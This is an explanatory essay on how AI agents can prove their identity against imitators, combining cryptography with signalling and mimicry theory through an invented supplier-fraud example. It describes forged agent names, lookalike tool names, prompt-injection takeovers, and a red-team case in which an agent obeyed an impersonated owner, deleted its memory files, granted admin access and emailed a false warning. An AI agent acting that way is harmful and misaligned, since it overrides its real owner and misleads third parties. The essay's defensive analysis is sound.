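# How legitimate AI agents can prove who they are when malicious agents imitate them

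## AI agents that speak for others, and how they are imitated

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf. It may write emails, fill in forms, book travel, place orders or negotiate with another firm's software. Unlike a chatbot, an agent deals with people and systems other than its user, and each of them has to decide whether to believe it.

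Agents came into wide use in 2024 and 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with them by mid-2025. Most of what agents do on other people's websites is harmless. The security company Cequence sampled 281,627 agent visits in October 2026, and 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products (Pogorelec, 2026, *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*). About one in seven involved a purchase, a booking, a login or an account change, and an impostor who can take these actions can steal money.

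An imitator with its own language model can copy a legitimate agent's tone, vocabulary and layout, and often its name, with almost no effort. An outsider dealing with the agent therefore needs signs of authenticity that a malicious agent cannot copy, or would be worse off for copying.

### The parties, and a request to change a bank account

In an invented example, Harrow Valves sells pump parts to Brightwell Foods. Harrow uses an AI agent for invoicing, and Brightwell uses another in its accounts department. Brightwell's agent receives a polite message with the right invoice number and amount. The sender writes that Harrow has changed banks and asks Brightwell to pay this month's £48,000 into the new account. Fraudsters sent such messages by email long before AI agents existed, but some honest suppliers do change banks.

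Harrow is the *principal*, the person or firm an agent acts for. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the agent and holds its keys. In this example it is Ledgerline, also an invented company, which makes software and runs invoicing agents for several thousand suppliers. The *model developer* trained the language model inside the agent and may not know that Harrow exists. Brightwell's accounts agent is the *receiver*, which must decide whether to accept the message as genuine. An *imitator* is a sender that copies the signs of a legitimate agent to pass for one.

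One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops the model behind ChatGPT Agent and runs the agent. But most of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued depend on another company's model, so a receiver who traces an agent to its model developer often still does not know who operates it.

### Four questions a receiver may be asking

"Who is this agent?" can mean four different things, and an answer to one of them settles little about the others.

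Even if Brightwell establishes that the message came from Ledgerline's servers, it still doesn't know who operates the agent that sent it. Ledgerline serves thousands of customers, and a fraudster can open an account there much as Harrow did.

*Who authorised it, and to do what?* Even if the agent really works for Harrow, Harrow may have set it up only to send invoices and chase late payers, with no power over bank details. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, defines authorisation formally. A user *u* has authorised an agent for permission *p* at time *t* only if *u* owns the agent, has delegated *p* to it for a period that includes *t*, and has not revoked the delegation. Each permission needs its own delegation, so permission to send invoices does not include permission to redirect payments.

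Brightwell might ask what software the agent is and learn the exact model and version. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that this is very little help in deciding whether to allow the request, and the fraudster may be running the same model. The question could also refer to any of three things that Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) separate in *AI Identity*: the trained model, the configured agent (the model plus its instructions and tools), and the process running on a particular machine. One configuration may be running as thousands of processes at once.

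*Do the agent and whoever is directing it mean well?* A bookkeeper at Harrow with full authority over the agent could enter her own account number. Brightwell would then find the right operator, a valid authorisation and the expected software, but the money would still go to her. Knowing that they mean well doesn't answer the other questions either. Harrow's agent might have taken the new account details from a forged letter and passed them on in good faith.

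A credential can identify an agent's operator, authority and software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a useful identity record should contain: the running instance, the operator, the human or process that authorised it, the tools available to it, the scope and duration of its authority, and enough evidence to reconstruct its actions later. None of these establishes intentions, though the evidence may help to assign blame afterwards. Otsuka and colleagues note that a language model may respond differently to the same input on two occasions, so even perfect proof of an agent's identity does not guarantee how it will behave.

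A receiver doesn't always need every answer. Flanagan notes that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning which person granted it. Brightwell needs to know that someone authorized to change Harrow's bank details approved the change, but it probably doesn't need the employee's name. This matters for privacy because an agent's tasks can reveal a person's medical condition or search for a new job.

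### Why an agent has no face to check

If a person phoned with the same request, a clerk at Brightwell might recognise the voice or ask to see a passport. Such checks work because a person keeps the same body for life. Otsuka and colleagues trace fingerprints, birth certificates and employment records back to that continuity and the legal standing that goes with it.

An AI agent's operator can copy its model and run it in many places at once. By default the agent may carry no memory from one session to the next, and a change to its instructions can suddenly alter its behaviour. The closest thing it has to a fingerprint is a hash, a short code computed from the model's file, but every copy of the file yields the same hash. An agent also has no legal personality, so whatever standing it has comes from its principal.

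Only 21.9% of organisations treat their AI agents as separate identities, according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite. The others run them on shared access keys or on credentials made for humans. If a customer gives an agent their own password, the website may be unable to tell the agent from the customer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warned in *Back to the Future* in August 2026. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in to websites, argues that agents should stop acting as if they were the user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites this position in its discussion of agent identity.

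Researchers and standards bodies disagree about how much existing identity technology will work for agents. Otsuka and colleagues want identity systems for agents designed from first principles, while NIST wants agents built on existing standards and sees mostly old mistakes coming back. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Otsuka and colleagues rate an existing standard for identifying running software as ready for use. They find the worst gaps in long chains of delegation and in what agents do after their identity is checked. Existing tools work well enough for the simpler job of tying a message to a name.

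### Domain names, keys, signatures and certificates

A *domain name* is the readable name of a place on the internet, such as harrowvalves.example. A public directory links the name to the numerical addresses that computers use to reach each other. Organisations called registrars rent these names out, and each name has only one holder at a time, which makes it useful as an identity. But only the exact spelling is unique, so anyone may rent harrow-valves.example if it is free.

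A sender can use a pair of keys to show that a message comes from the holder of a name. The *secret key* is a very large number that the sender keeps to itself. The *public key* is a second number that the sender computes from the secret key and publishes. Recovering the secret key from the public key should take too much computing to be practical.

A *digital signature* is a code that the sender's computer calculates from the secret key and the message. The receiver runs a check on the message, the signature and the public key, which either passes or fails. A forger can trace a handwritten signature because it looks much the same on every document, but a digital signature is different for each message. The check fails if someone changes one digit of the account number or moves the signature to another letter. An attacker can still resend the whole message unaltered, so signed messages usually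 carry a date or a serial number.

All this assumes that an attacker has no practical way to produce a valid signature on a new message, even if they can obtain signatures on messages of their own choosing. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* states the assumption in this form, which is standard.

Brightwell still has to know whose public key it is using, since a fraudster can make a pair of keys in a second and label it "Harrow". A *certificate* is a digitally signed statement that a certain public key belongs to the holder of a certain domain name. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the name, and web browsers come with a list of authorities to trust. For the most common kind of certificate, the authority checks nothing more, so the holder of harrow-valves.example can get one as easily as Harrow can.

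A signature shows that the sender has a secret key without revealing it, whereas a password requires the sender to hand over the secret itself. The same is true of API keys and bearer tokens, the strings of characters that many agents use to access online services. NIST stresses that these strings do not prove identity, since anyone who obtains one can use it.

### Forms of imitation

The simplest method is to *copy an agent's exact name*. Every program that visits a website sends a line of text called the user agent, which gives the program's name, and its author can put anything there. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, GreyNoise, a company that monitors automated scanning of the internet, recorded scanners using the names of six crawlers that collect web pages for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The user agent they used for Anthropic's ClaudeBot was identical to the real one.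 Real crawlers read pages, but these scanners requested files where careless site owners leave passwords and cloud access keys.

The forgers were not especially careful. One of their names, Google-Extended, appeared in 263,849 sessions, although no Google crawler sends it. Publishers use that name to opt out of AI training. The network addresses confirmed that the names were false. A scanner can easily send a false name, but if it fakes its return address, the reply goes to the real owner of that address instead. GreyNoise compared all 824 addresses behind the six names with the lists that the four companies publish, and none matched. Its data cover only requests, so it is unknown whether any site disclosed a secret.

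In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent, Pogorelec reports. All of them went to the sign-in page, where attackers were trying stolen passwords in bulk, and all of them failed. The fake visits were about one and a half times as numerous as all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

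DataDome (2026) tried a forged ChatGPT-style name on roughly 700,000 sites, and 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged it. DataDome sells protection against bots, so it benefits from an alarming figure, and a site that loads a page for a forged agent would not necessarily approve a payment from it. But legitimate operators do make forgery easier. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only seven published both a stable name and the addresses they use, six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser, and one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. As long as so many legitimate agents offer no proof of identity, a website can't reliably treat missing proof as a sign of fraud.

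Agents also fall for forged names. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents in a live laboratory setting. One researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent saw that the account number had not changed and refused to treat the researcher as its owner. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. There the agent accepted the researcher as Chris, deleted the files holding its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative access. Several researchers had tried to pose as the owner and failed before one found this gap, so the case shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.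 As a partial remedy, the team suggests writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's instructions so that the agent can compare it with the sender's.

An imitator using a *lookalike name* registers a name that a hurried reader will mistake for another, so it doesn't have to forge anything. *Security of Internet of Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a malicious tool registered as "mcp-github" in the hope that agents will call it instead of "github-mcp". A message from harrow-valves.example can carry a valid signature and certificate, and Brightwell's check will correctly show that it came from harrow-valves.example. The check helps only if Brightwell already has the right spelling on file.

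An imitator can also *take over a genuine agent*, either by stealing its keys or by planting instructions in something it reads (prompt injection). The passwords and cloud keys that GreyNoise's scanners were looking for could be used for such a takeover, so an imitator that starts with a forged name can end up acting under a real one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* defines impersonation as passing an identity check with an identifier that belongs to somebody else. If nobody can forge signatures, that mostly means using stolen or borrowed keys. Receivers have difficulty detecting a takeover because the name, address and signature are all authentic. In a follow-up to the Discord test, Shapira and colleagues had a false "Chris" tell the agent to warn everyone it knew about a dangerous man they had made up. The agent emailed its whole contact list, so the recipients got the false warning from the genuine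 agent.

Last, the imitator may *arrive as a respectable newcomer*, without copying anyone in particular. Suppose a firm called Northgate Receivables writes to Brightwell's agent to say that it has bought Harrow's unpaid invoices and that payment should now go to Northgate. Companies do sell their invoices, so the story is plausible. Northgate has a valid domain name, certificate and keys of its own, all set up last Tuesday. Wang and colleagues describe agents that state a harmless purpose to gain access, behave well for a while and then start probing for confidential data. They also describe one attacker creating thousands of agents at once, each with an invented description, to outvote the honest members of a group. Checking names will not expose Northgate, because it is who it says it is. Brightwell would need evidence that only an honest firm would find it profitable to provide.

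## What keeps a signal honest

Northgate can write anything to Brightwell's agent, because sending words takes almost no effort. Since the 1970s, economists have studied the same problem in job applicants who overstate their abilities, and biologists have studied it in animals that look stronger than they are. In both fields, a *signal* is something a sender shows to change what a receiver believes. A *cue* also gives information, but nobody produced it for that purpose. For example, Brightwell can tell from Harrow's loaded lorries that Harrow has stock, although Harrow bought the lorries to move valves.

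A receiver can rely on a signal if sending it pays for honest senders and does not pay for imitators. Let *B* be what an honest sender gains when the receiver believes it, and *C* what the signal costs that sender. Let *b* and *c* be the imitator's gain and cost. The *separating condition* is then:

*B* > *C* and *c* > *b*

The imitator's cost *c* includes any punishment it can expect. If producing the signal costs *k*, and the imitator has a chance *p* of incurring a penalty *F*, then *c* = *k* + *pF*. Honest senders stop sending the signal if their benefit *B* falls below their cost *C*. If *c* falls below the imitator's benefit *b*, imitators send the signal too, and the receiver learns nothing from seeing it.

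All this matters only when somebody gains from deceiving the receiver. Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) recounts how the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still be informative when the sender and the receiver want similar things. Számadó and Penn describe a consistent result from an experiment with birds, in which costs kept signals honest where the two sides' interests conflicted but made no difference where they matched. A plain message is not enough for a request to redirect £48,000, but it may be enough when Harrow's agent and Brightwell's agent are fixing a delivery time, because both want the lorry to arrive when someone is there to unload it.

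### Spence's job market

The economist Michael Spence worked out the condition that keeps a signal honest in hiring. In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), an employer can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Weaker workers are worth 1 to the employer and stronger workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs a weaker worker 1 and a stronger worker half as much, counting effort as well as money.

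Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *t* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold raises a worker's wage by 1. It costs weaker workers *t*, so they won't study if *t* is above 1, and it costs stronger workers *t*/2, so they will study if *t* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. At 1.5, for instance, education costs weaker workers 1.5 and stronger workers 0.75, while the wage increase is 1 for both. Education in this example teaches nothing useful. The employer can rely on it only because it costs weaker workers more, and Spence points out that without this difference everyone would invest in the same way.

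Honest senders can lose considerably from signaling. If half the workers belong to each group and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With an education threshold of 1.5, weaker workers get 1 and stronger workers keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 after the cost of studying, so every worker is worse off than without signaling. A stronger worker who refused to study would get only 1.

In Spence's model, an employer starts with a belief about what education shows about a worker, hires people, watches how they perform and adjusts the belief. The belief stops changing once experience keeps confirming it. If education suddenly becomes much easier for weaker workers to get, the belief becomes wrong, but the employer finds that out only by hiring some of them. Written job applications have lost value in a similar way now that language models can draft them. A firm that relies on an outdated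 sign of authenticity may likewise discover the problem only after paying a fraudster.

### Zahavi's handicaps and Grafen's model

Two years after Spence's article, the biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that the danger of a peacock's train makes it a reliable sign of quality, since only a fine male could survive with such a burden. Darwin had assumed that males bear the dangers of such ornaments because the ornaments win them mates. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) quotes Zahavi's later summary that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". He also came to hold that signals must be wasteful, meaning that they burden the signaller more than conveying the message requires.

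This leaves out what stops a sickly peacock from growing the same train at the same risk. If he could, a peahen would learn nothing by looking at it.

Alan Grafen, also a biologist, supplied the missing part in 1990 with a mathematical model. In his main example, a male's fitness is *p*^*r* × *q*^*a*, where *p* is how good the females take him to be, *r* sets how much their opinion matters to his breeding, *q* is his true quality, between 0 and 1, and *a* is how much he displays. His chance of survival is *q*^*a*. Two more units of display cut that chance to 49% of what it was for a male of quality 0.7, and to 25% for a male of quality 0.5. Both males would benefit from the females' good opinion, but the weaker one has to risk much more to get it.

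Grafen presented the model as a vindication of Zahavi, and most textbooks followed him.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Penn and Számadó accept Grafen's mathematics but reject his conclusion. The males in the model waste nothing, since each displays as much as is worthwhile for a male of his quality. For a weak male, the extra risk of displaying more would outweigh the extra matings, so he doesn't. The signals are both honest and costly, but it doesn't follow that the cost makes them honest.

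Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, put the objection more strongly, arguing that a cost to honest senders is neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty. It is not sufficient because a cost that falls equally on everybody does not separate honest senders from cheats. To show that it is not necessary, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out the costs that keep a signal honest in a general class of models. In these models, the cost to honest senders could take any value, including a negative one, which means that they benefit from sending the signal. The reason is fairly simple when costs and benefits are added together. If every sender receives a fixed sum that depends on what it truly is and not on which signal it sends, honest senders are better off, perhaps enough to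 have no overall cost, but a cheat still has exactly as much to lose by exaggerating.

The experiment by Számadó, Samu and Takács tested this on 196 students in Budapest. The computer secretly assigned each sender high or low quality, and the sender then chose between a modest signal and a bold one. Senders earned 1,200 forints if the receiver gave them a resource. Receivers earned the same for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. In one set of games, the bold signal cost high-quality senders 200 forints more than the modest one and low-quality senders 1,500 more, which exceeded the 1,200 they could earn. These costs met the separating condition, and 71% of signals were honest. When the bold signal cost both kinds of sender an extra 1,500 forints, 56% of signals were honest. When the two signals cost the same, 49% were, about what chance would give.

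The experimenters also varied whether high-quality senders paid for the bold signal, sent it free or received money for sending it. Honesty stayed between 57% and 60%, with no significant difference. The students fell far short of the theoretical ideal. Even in the most favourable games, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time. Meeting the condition therefore made honesty more common but did not guarantee it.

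Defenders of costly signalling have since given up the claim that honest signals must be costly to send. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, acknowledge that Grafen's 1990 model predicted a cost in every case and that later models showed otherwise. They keep the name "costly signalling" because they think the high cost of faking keeps both low-cost and high-cost signals honest. Fraser, in *Costly signalling theories*, would extend the name to signals that stay honest because others punish liars. Számadó, Zachar and Penn prefer the term "trade-offs", since a cost means little unless it is compared with the accompanying benefit.

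The two camps now disagree mostly about what to call a signal that puts no burden on honest senders but is ruinous to fake. Zahavi's claim that honest signals must handicap the sender was a factual one, and it was wrong. Számadó and colleagues think the remaining dispute over the name matters, because they think the label led biologists to spend years measuring the burden on honest animals when they should have been comparing what a cheat would lose and gain. Anyone designing checks for AI agents could make the same mistake by assuming that a burdensome application form is secure.

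Biernaskie and colleagues also model how much exaggeration an honest signal needs. They start from a cue, such as the length of a bird's tail, which has a best value for flying. If that best length rises steeply with a male's quality, a weak male would fly very badly with a strong male's tail, so strong males need hardly any exaggeration to stand out. If it barely rises, a weak male loses little flying ability by growing a strong male's tail, so strong males have to grow longer and longer tails to set themselves apart. When a sign becomes easy to copy, honest senders may therefore respond by putting more resources into it.

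### When imitation becomes cheap

Suppose a sender, honest or not, gains 100 if Brightwell believes it. The signal is a letter full of accurate detail about the two firms' past dealings. Writing it costs Harrow 5, because its staff remember the dealings, and costs a fraudster 120 in research. Then a language model that can search leaked files and write in Harrow's style cuts the fraudster's cost to 1. Brightwell might respond by demanding longer letters, more forms or a fee, which would raise everyone's costs.

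| Situation | Harrow is left with | The fraudster is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation costs 120 | 100 − 5 = 95 | 100 − 120 = −20 |
| Imitation costs 1 | 100 − 5 = 95 | 100 − 1 = 99 |
| Everyone pays 90 more | 100 − 95 = 5 | 100 − 91 = 9 |
| Everyone pays 97 more | 100 − 102 = −2 | 100 − 98 = 2 |

An extra charge stops the fraudster only if it exceeds 99, but Harrow gives up once it exceeds 95, so no charge can stop the fraudster alone. At 97, Brightwell receives only fraudulent letters. Charging both the same amount can help if imitation still costs more than honesty. If the fraudster's cost had fallen only to 20, any charge between 80 and 95 would have stopped the fraudster but not Harrow, though Harrow would have kept less than 15 of its original 95.

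If Harrow uses a digital signature instead of the letter, its computer can sign a message in a fraction of a second, so the cost to Harrow might be 0.01, leaving it with 99.99. A fraudster without Harrow's secret key would need more computing power than anyone has to forge the signature. The signature therefore distinguishes honest senders from fraudsters even though it takes the honest sender almost no effort, as Penn and Számadó's argument allows.

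However, the fraudster may have a cheaper option than breaking the mathematics behind the signature. If a thief is selling Harrow's key for 30, the fraudster can buy it and still make a profit of 70 from imitation, so the signature no longer distinguishes Harrow from the fraudster. In the separating condition, *c* is always the cost of the cheapest way to produce a convincing signal.

### Holding off an imitator

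The old letter relied on a *higher production cost*. That protection lasts only until the technology changes, and neither Harrow nor Brightwell controls when that happens. A receiver may not notice that the protection is gone, because the letters look the same as before.

Some signs are practically impossible to fake. Biologists call these indices, and their usual example is the roar of the red deer, whose pitch structure depends on the length of the stag's vocal tract, and therefore on his size. (Spence uses the same word differently, for traits such as age that an applicant cannot choose.) Számadó, Zachar and Penn object that it is very hard to establish whether an animal cannot fake a signal or just would not gain by faking it. The case that digital signatures are practically impossible to fake is stronger, because cryptographers can at least state the problem a forger would have to solve.

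Brightwell can also offer a *smaller benefit* without changing the cost of imitation. It might send only £500 to any new account and hold back the other £47,500 until Harrow confirms through its usual contact that the £500 has arrived. An honest supplier would lose a few days' interest, while a fraudster would get about 1% of what it was after, roughly equal to the cost of imitation in the example's units.

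An equal fee can work if trustworthy and untrustworthy agents already gain different amounts from being trusted. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, model a truster facing two types, one with a long future in the relationship and one with a short future. As an invented example, suppose a supplier earns 30 on each order and has an 80% chance of another order after each one. It can expect to earn 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150 in total. A supplier with only a 50% chance of another order can expect 60 from behaving well, so it would rather cheat once for 80. A fee of 100 is worth paying for the first supplier, which expects 150, but not for the second, which would make only 80 by cheating. In general, the fee must be higher than the gain from a single betrayal and lower than the value of the lasting relationship, both measured against what each type would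 have had without any trust.

Przepiorka and Diekmann ran the game in laboratories in Britain, Russia and Switzerland. Players with a long future mostly behaved as the model predicts, but the chance to signal did not raise overall trust, and under some conditions lowered it. Przepiorka and Diekmann argue that this was probably because many players with a short future honoured trust anyway. Demanding proof from everyone can do more harm than good if few senders would have cheated, so whether to demand it depends partly on how many imitators a receiver should expect.

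*Later punishment* raises the imitator's cost without charging honest senders in advance. Take the fraudster whose letter costs 1 and brings in 100, and add a penalty of 500. If *p* is the chance of paying the penalty, cheating loses money once 1 + 500*p* exceeds 100, which happens when *p* is about one in five. If the fraudster can usually avoid the penalty by changing its name, and pays only one time in fifty, its expected cost is 11 and it still keeps 89. Punishment also does little to deter a sender with nothing left to lose. Számadó, Zachar and Penn cite evidence that some animals invest more in sexual display as their chances of survival fall, and suggest that such signals may become dishonest. A fraudster who plans to abandon a name after one large payment is in a similar position.

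### Trusting the sign, and knowing whose it is

Przepiorka and Diekmann draw on the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who divided the problem of trust in two. The first problem is whether the sender has qualities that would make it deal fairly, such as honesty or a stake in future orders. Brightwell can't see those qualities, so it looks for signs of them. The second problem is whether to trust the signs, because a fraudster knows which ones Brightwell looks for and has reason to display them. Brightwell has to settle this second problem before it can conclude anything about the sender.

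Brightwell should base that decision on the separating condition, which a sign meets if somebody without the quality would not gain by showing it. A polite tone does not meet it, because an impostor can be polite and still gain. A long guarantee does better. In Przepiorka and Diekmann's example, a dealer who sells bad used cars cannot afford to guarantee them for three years.

The guarantee is a signal of *quality*. It shows what the dealer is like, and can work even on a customer who has never heard of the firm. A face, a name or a digital signature is a signal of *identity*, because it shows which person or firm the receiver is dealing with. Bacharach and Gambetta explained how this can help with trust indirectly. If the receiver recognises a party it has found reliable before, it can apply that earlier judgement to the new encounter.

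Brightwell has a record of six years of punctual deliveries from Harrow. A valid signature shows that today's message comes from Harrow, and the record gives Brightwell a reason to believe the message. Northgate's signature is equally valid, but Brightwell has no such record for Northgate.

A signature meets the separating condition as proof that the signer is Harrow, because signing as Harrow costs Harrow almost nothing and costs everyone else far more than they could gain. It fails the condition as proof of honesty, because a crooked firm can sign in its own name for the same 0.01 as an honest one.

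A known name is reliable evidence of a quality only if the quality lasts as long as the identity does. If Harrow's owner sells the company, the buyer can take over its name and key immediately, but the six years of punctual deliveries are evidence only about the people who made them.

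## How many imitators to expect, and how much checking it takes

Whether Brightwell should check a sender depends partly on how many genuine-looking senders are frauds. That number changes with Brightwell's behaviour, because fraudsters try more often where they expect to succeed. Biologists have studied a similar problem in animals that copy another species' warning colours.

### Harmless animals in warning colours

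Coral snakes are venomous and brightly banded, and predators tend to avoid them. The scarlet kingsnake has similar bands but no venom. This is *Batesian mimicry*, named after the naturalist Henry Walter Bates, in which a harmless species gains protection by resembling a harmful one. The protection depends on the harmful species living nearby. *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry* (Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues, 2018) cites a field study in which carnivores attacked replica kingsnakes more often where there were no coral snakes.

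Their own experiment used two butterflies, one presumed toxic and the other an edible copy with very slightly different white patches. They had counted 36 of the toxic species and 22 of the copy at a site in Costa Rica, and 84 and 1 at a site in Ecuador. At each site they put out 500 paper butterflies of each species for four days, with plasticine bodies that would show beak marks. In Costa Rica, birds attacked 11.2% of the copies and 6.0% of the originals. In Ecuador they attacked 1.8% of the copies and 2.0% of the originals, so where the copy was rare, it was about as safe as the original.

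The comparison covers only two sites, and they differed in other ways. Birds in Ecuador attacked everything less, including an edible butterfly that resembled neither species. The share of copies at which copying stops working also varies. Finkbeiner and colleagues cite an older cage experiment in which copies stayed protected even when they made up 60% of the prey.

The Costa Rican birds could apparently tell the two species apart, so the originals kept much of their protection. But imitators can also harm the originals. Science News' *Rethinking Bad Taste* describes an experiment on two lawns in Liverpool, where researchers set out dough slugs of varying nastiness for garden birds. When a very nasty slug had an equally common, half-nasty lookalike, birds attacked it more than they attacked another nasty slug with no lookalike.

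Some biologists doubt that protection depends on the ratio of copies to originals. In the simulation in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, it depended on the absolute number of originals, and adding copies often did not harm the originals. Many earlier experiments had kept the total number of prey constant, so every added copy replaced an original. The ratio still matters to Brightwell because it determines the chance that a message it receives is false.

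### When a check is worth making

A bird tests a butterfly it is unsure about by biting it, and Brightwell can test a request by phoning the supplier on the number it already has. The political scientist James Fearon modelled the choice of whether to check in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013), using examples such as teenagers with fake IDs and taxpayers hiding income. In his model, the receiver decides whether to investigate and genuine senders do nothing special, unlike in Spence's job market, where stronger workers make the effort to set themselves apart and the employer cannot investigate.

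Suppose small suppliers ask Brightwell to change their bank details, and each has an unpaid invoice for £1,000. Of every 1,000 possible senders, 700 are genuine suppliers and 300 are fraudsters who could pose as one.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *β* | Share of possible senders who could imitate | 30% |
| *d* | Receiver's cost for one check | £20 |
| *l* | Receiver's loss when an imitator gets through | £1,000 |
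| *p* | Chance that an imitator survives a check | 0.2 |
| *v* | Imitator's gain from getting through | £500 |
| *c* | Imitator's penalty when a check catches it | £100 at first |
| *e* | Imitator's cost of trying, which varies between imitators | Spread evenly from £0 to £400 |

The letters are Fearon's, and two of them have changed meaning since the separating condition. There, *c* covered everything an imitator lost by imitating. Here, *c* is only the penalty, and *p* is the chance of surviving a check.

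Let *s* be the share of imitators among all the senders who look genuine. If Brightwell pays without checking, it loses *sl* on average. If it checks, it spends *d* and still loses *spl*, because some imitators talk their way through the phone call. The two options cost the same when *sl* = *d* + *spl*, which gives

*s\** = *d* / (*l*(1 − *p*)) = 20 / (1,000 × 0.8) = 2.5%

Brightwell should phone only if it thinks that more than 2.5% of such requests are false. For Harrow's £48,000 invoice, the same £20 call is worth making if more than about one request in 1,900 is false.

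This formula does not include the imitators' gains or penalties. If more than 2.5% of apparent suppliers are frauds, Brightwell checks more often, and imitation becomes less profitable. If fewer are, Brightwell checks less often, and more fraudsters try. The share settles at 2.5%, where Brightwell has no reason to change how often it checks.

How often that is depends on the fraudsters. Let *g* be the fraction of requests that Brightwell checks. The chance of catching any one imitator is then *g*(1 − *p*), and an imitator that Brightwell catches misses out on *v* and also pays *c*. Its expected profit is therefore *v* − *g*(1 − *p*)(*v* + *c*) − *e*. Fraudsters with low costs try and those with high costs stay away. Somewhere between them is a fraudster with cost *e\** who just breaks even. Setting that fraudster's profit to zero gives the checking rate:

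*g\** = (*v* − *e\**) / ((1 − *p*)(*v* + *c*))

With 700 genuine suppliers, a 2.5% share means about 18 imitators, since 18 out of 718 is 2.5%. Those 18 are the 6% of the 300 fraudsters with the lowest costs, which range from zero to about £24. Putting *e\** = 24 into the formula gives 476/480, so Brightwell checks about 99% of requests.

### No checking, some checking, or checking everyone

That result is the middle one of Fearon's three cases. If each fraud cost Brightwell only £60, phoning would be worthwhile only if imitators made up more than 42% of apparent suppliers. Even if all 300 fraudsters tried, they would make up only 30%, so Brightwell would check nobody, and every fraudster whose gain exceeded the cost of trying would succeed.

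At the other extreme, some fraudsters try even when they are certain to be checked. Before the cost of trying, they expect to gain *pv* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is 100 − 80 = £20 here, so anyone who can imitate for less than £20 will still do it. If these fraudsters alone make up more than 2.5% of apparent suppliers, Brightwell checks everyone but cannot bring the share of imitators down to 2.5%, because it has no further checks to add.

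Now suppose language models cut the highest cost of imitation from £400 to £40. Half of the 300 fraudsters can then imitate a supplier for less than £20, so 150 of them try. They make up 17.6% of the 850 apparent suppliers, even though Brightwell phones every one.

With a penalty of £200, however, an imitator certain to be checked would expect to lose £60 (£100 − £160), before spending anything on the attempt. Checking everyone would therefore deter all imitators, so Brightwell can check fewer, and the share stays at 2.5%.

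| Penalty | Highest cost of imitation | Requests checked | Imitators who try | Share of apparent suppliers | Imitators who get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £400 | 99% | 18 | 2.5% | 4 |
| £100 | £40 | 100% | 150 | 17.6% | 30 |
| £200 | £400 | 85% | 18 | 2.5% | 6 |
| £200 | £40 | 89% | 18 | 2.5% | 5 |

Cheaper imitation therefore leads first to more checking. With the £100 penalty, the share of imitators stays at 2.5% until the highest cost of imitation falls to about £334. At that point Brightwell is checking everyone, so any further fall brings in more imitators. With a penalty above *pv*/(1 − *p*), or £125, checking would keep the share at 2.5% even if imitation cost nothing.

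### Who pays for the checking

In the three rows with a 2.5% share, Brightwell's average cost is £25 per request, whether it phones or not. When it goes from checking 85% of requests to 89%, it spends as much on the extra calls as it saves on fraud. The genuine suppliers are worse off because more of them wait for a phone call before being paid, and Fearon's model doesn't include that wait. In the row with 150 imitators, Brightwell's cost rises to about £55 per request, of which £20 is the call and £35 is fraud that the call misses.

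Some organisations may check so little because checks annoy honest people. Fearon notes that the US tax authority audited about one return in 130. In his model, that rate would deter cheating only if taxpayers thought getting caught would hurt them about 130 times as much as cheating would benefit them. He suspects that Congress keeps audits rare because voters dislike them.

Fearon also finds that a receiver in the middle case would do better if it could commit to checking everyone. With the £200 penalty, a believable promise to phone every supplier would deter all the fraudsters, and Brightwell would pay £20 per request instead of £25. The promise is hard to keep because once the frauds stop, every call looks like a waste of £20. Shops deal with this by telling their clerks to ask every customer for ID, and Brightwell could build the phone call into its payment software so that neither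 a clerk nor an agent can skip it.

### Do stronger penalties help?

In the table, when the highest cost is £400, doubling the penalty leaves the number of imitators at 18 and lets slightly more of them through, because Brightwell checks less. Game theorists have long known this paradox from a simpler model called the inspection game.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested this theory on 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig. Some could steal 5 points at a time from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. The punishment for a detected theft was either 6 or 25 points. In theory, the higher punishment should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and thefts also fell.

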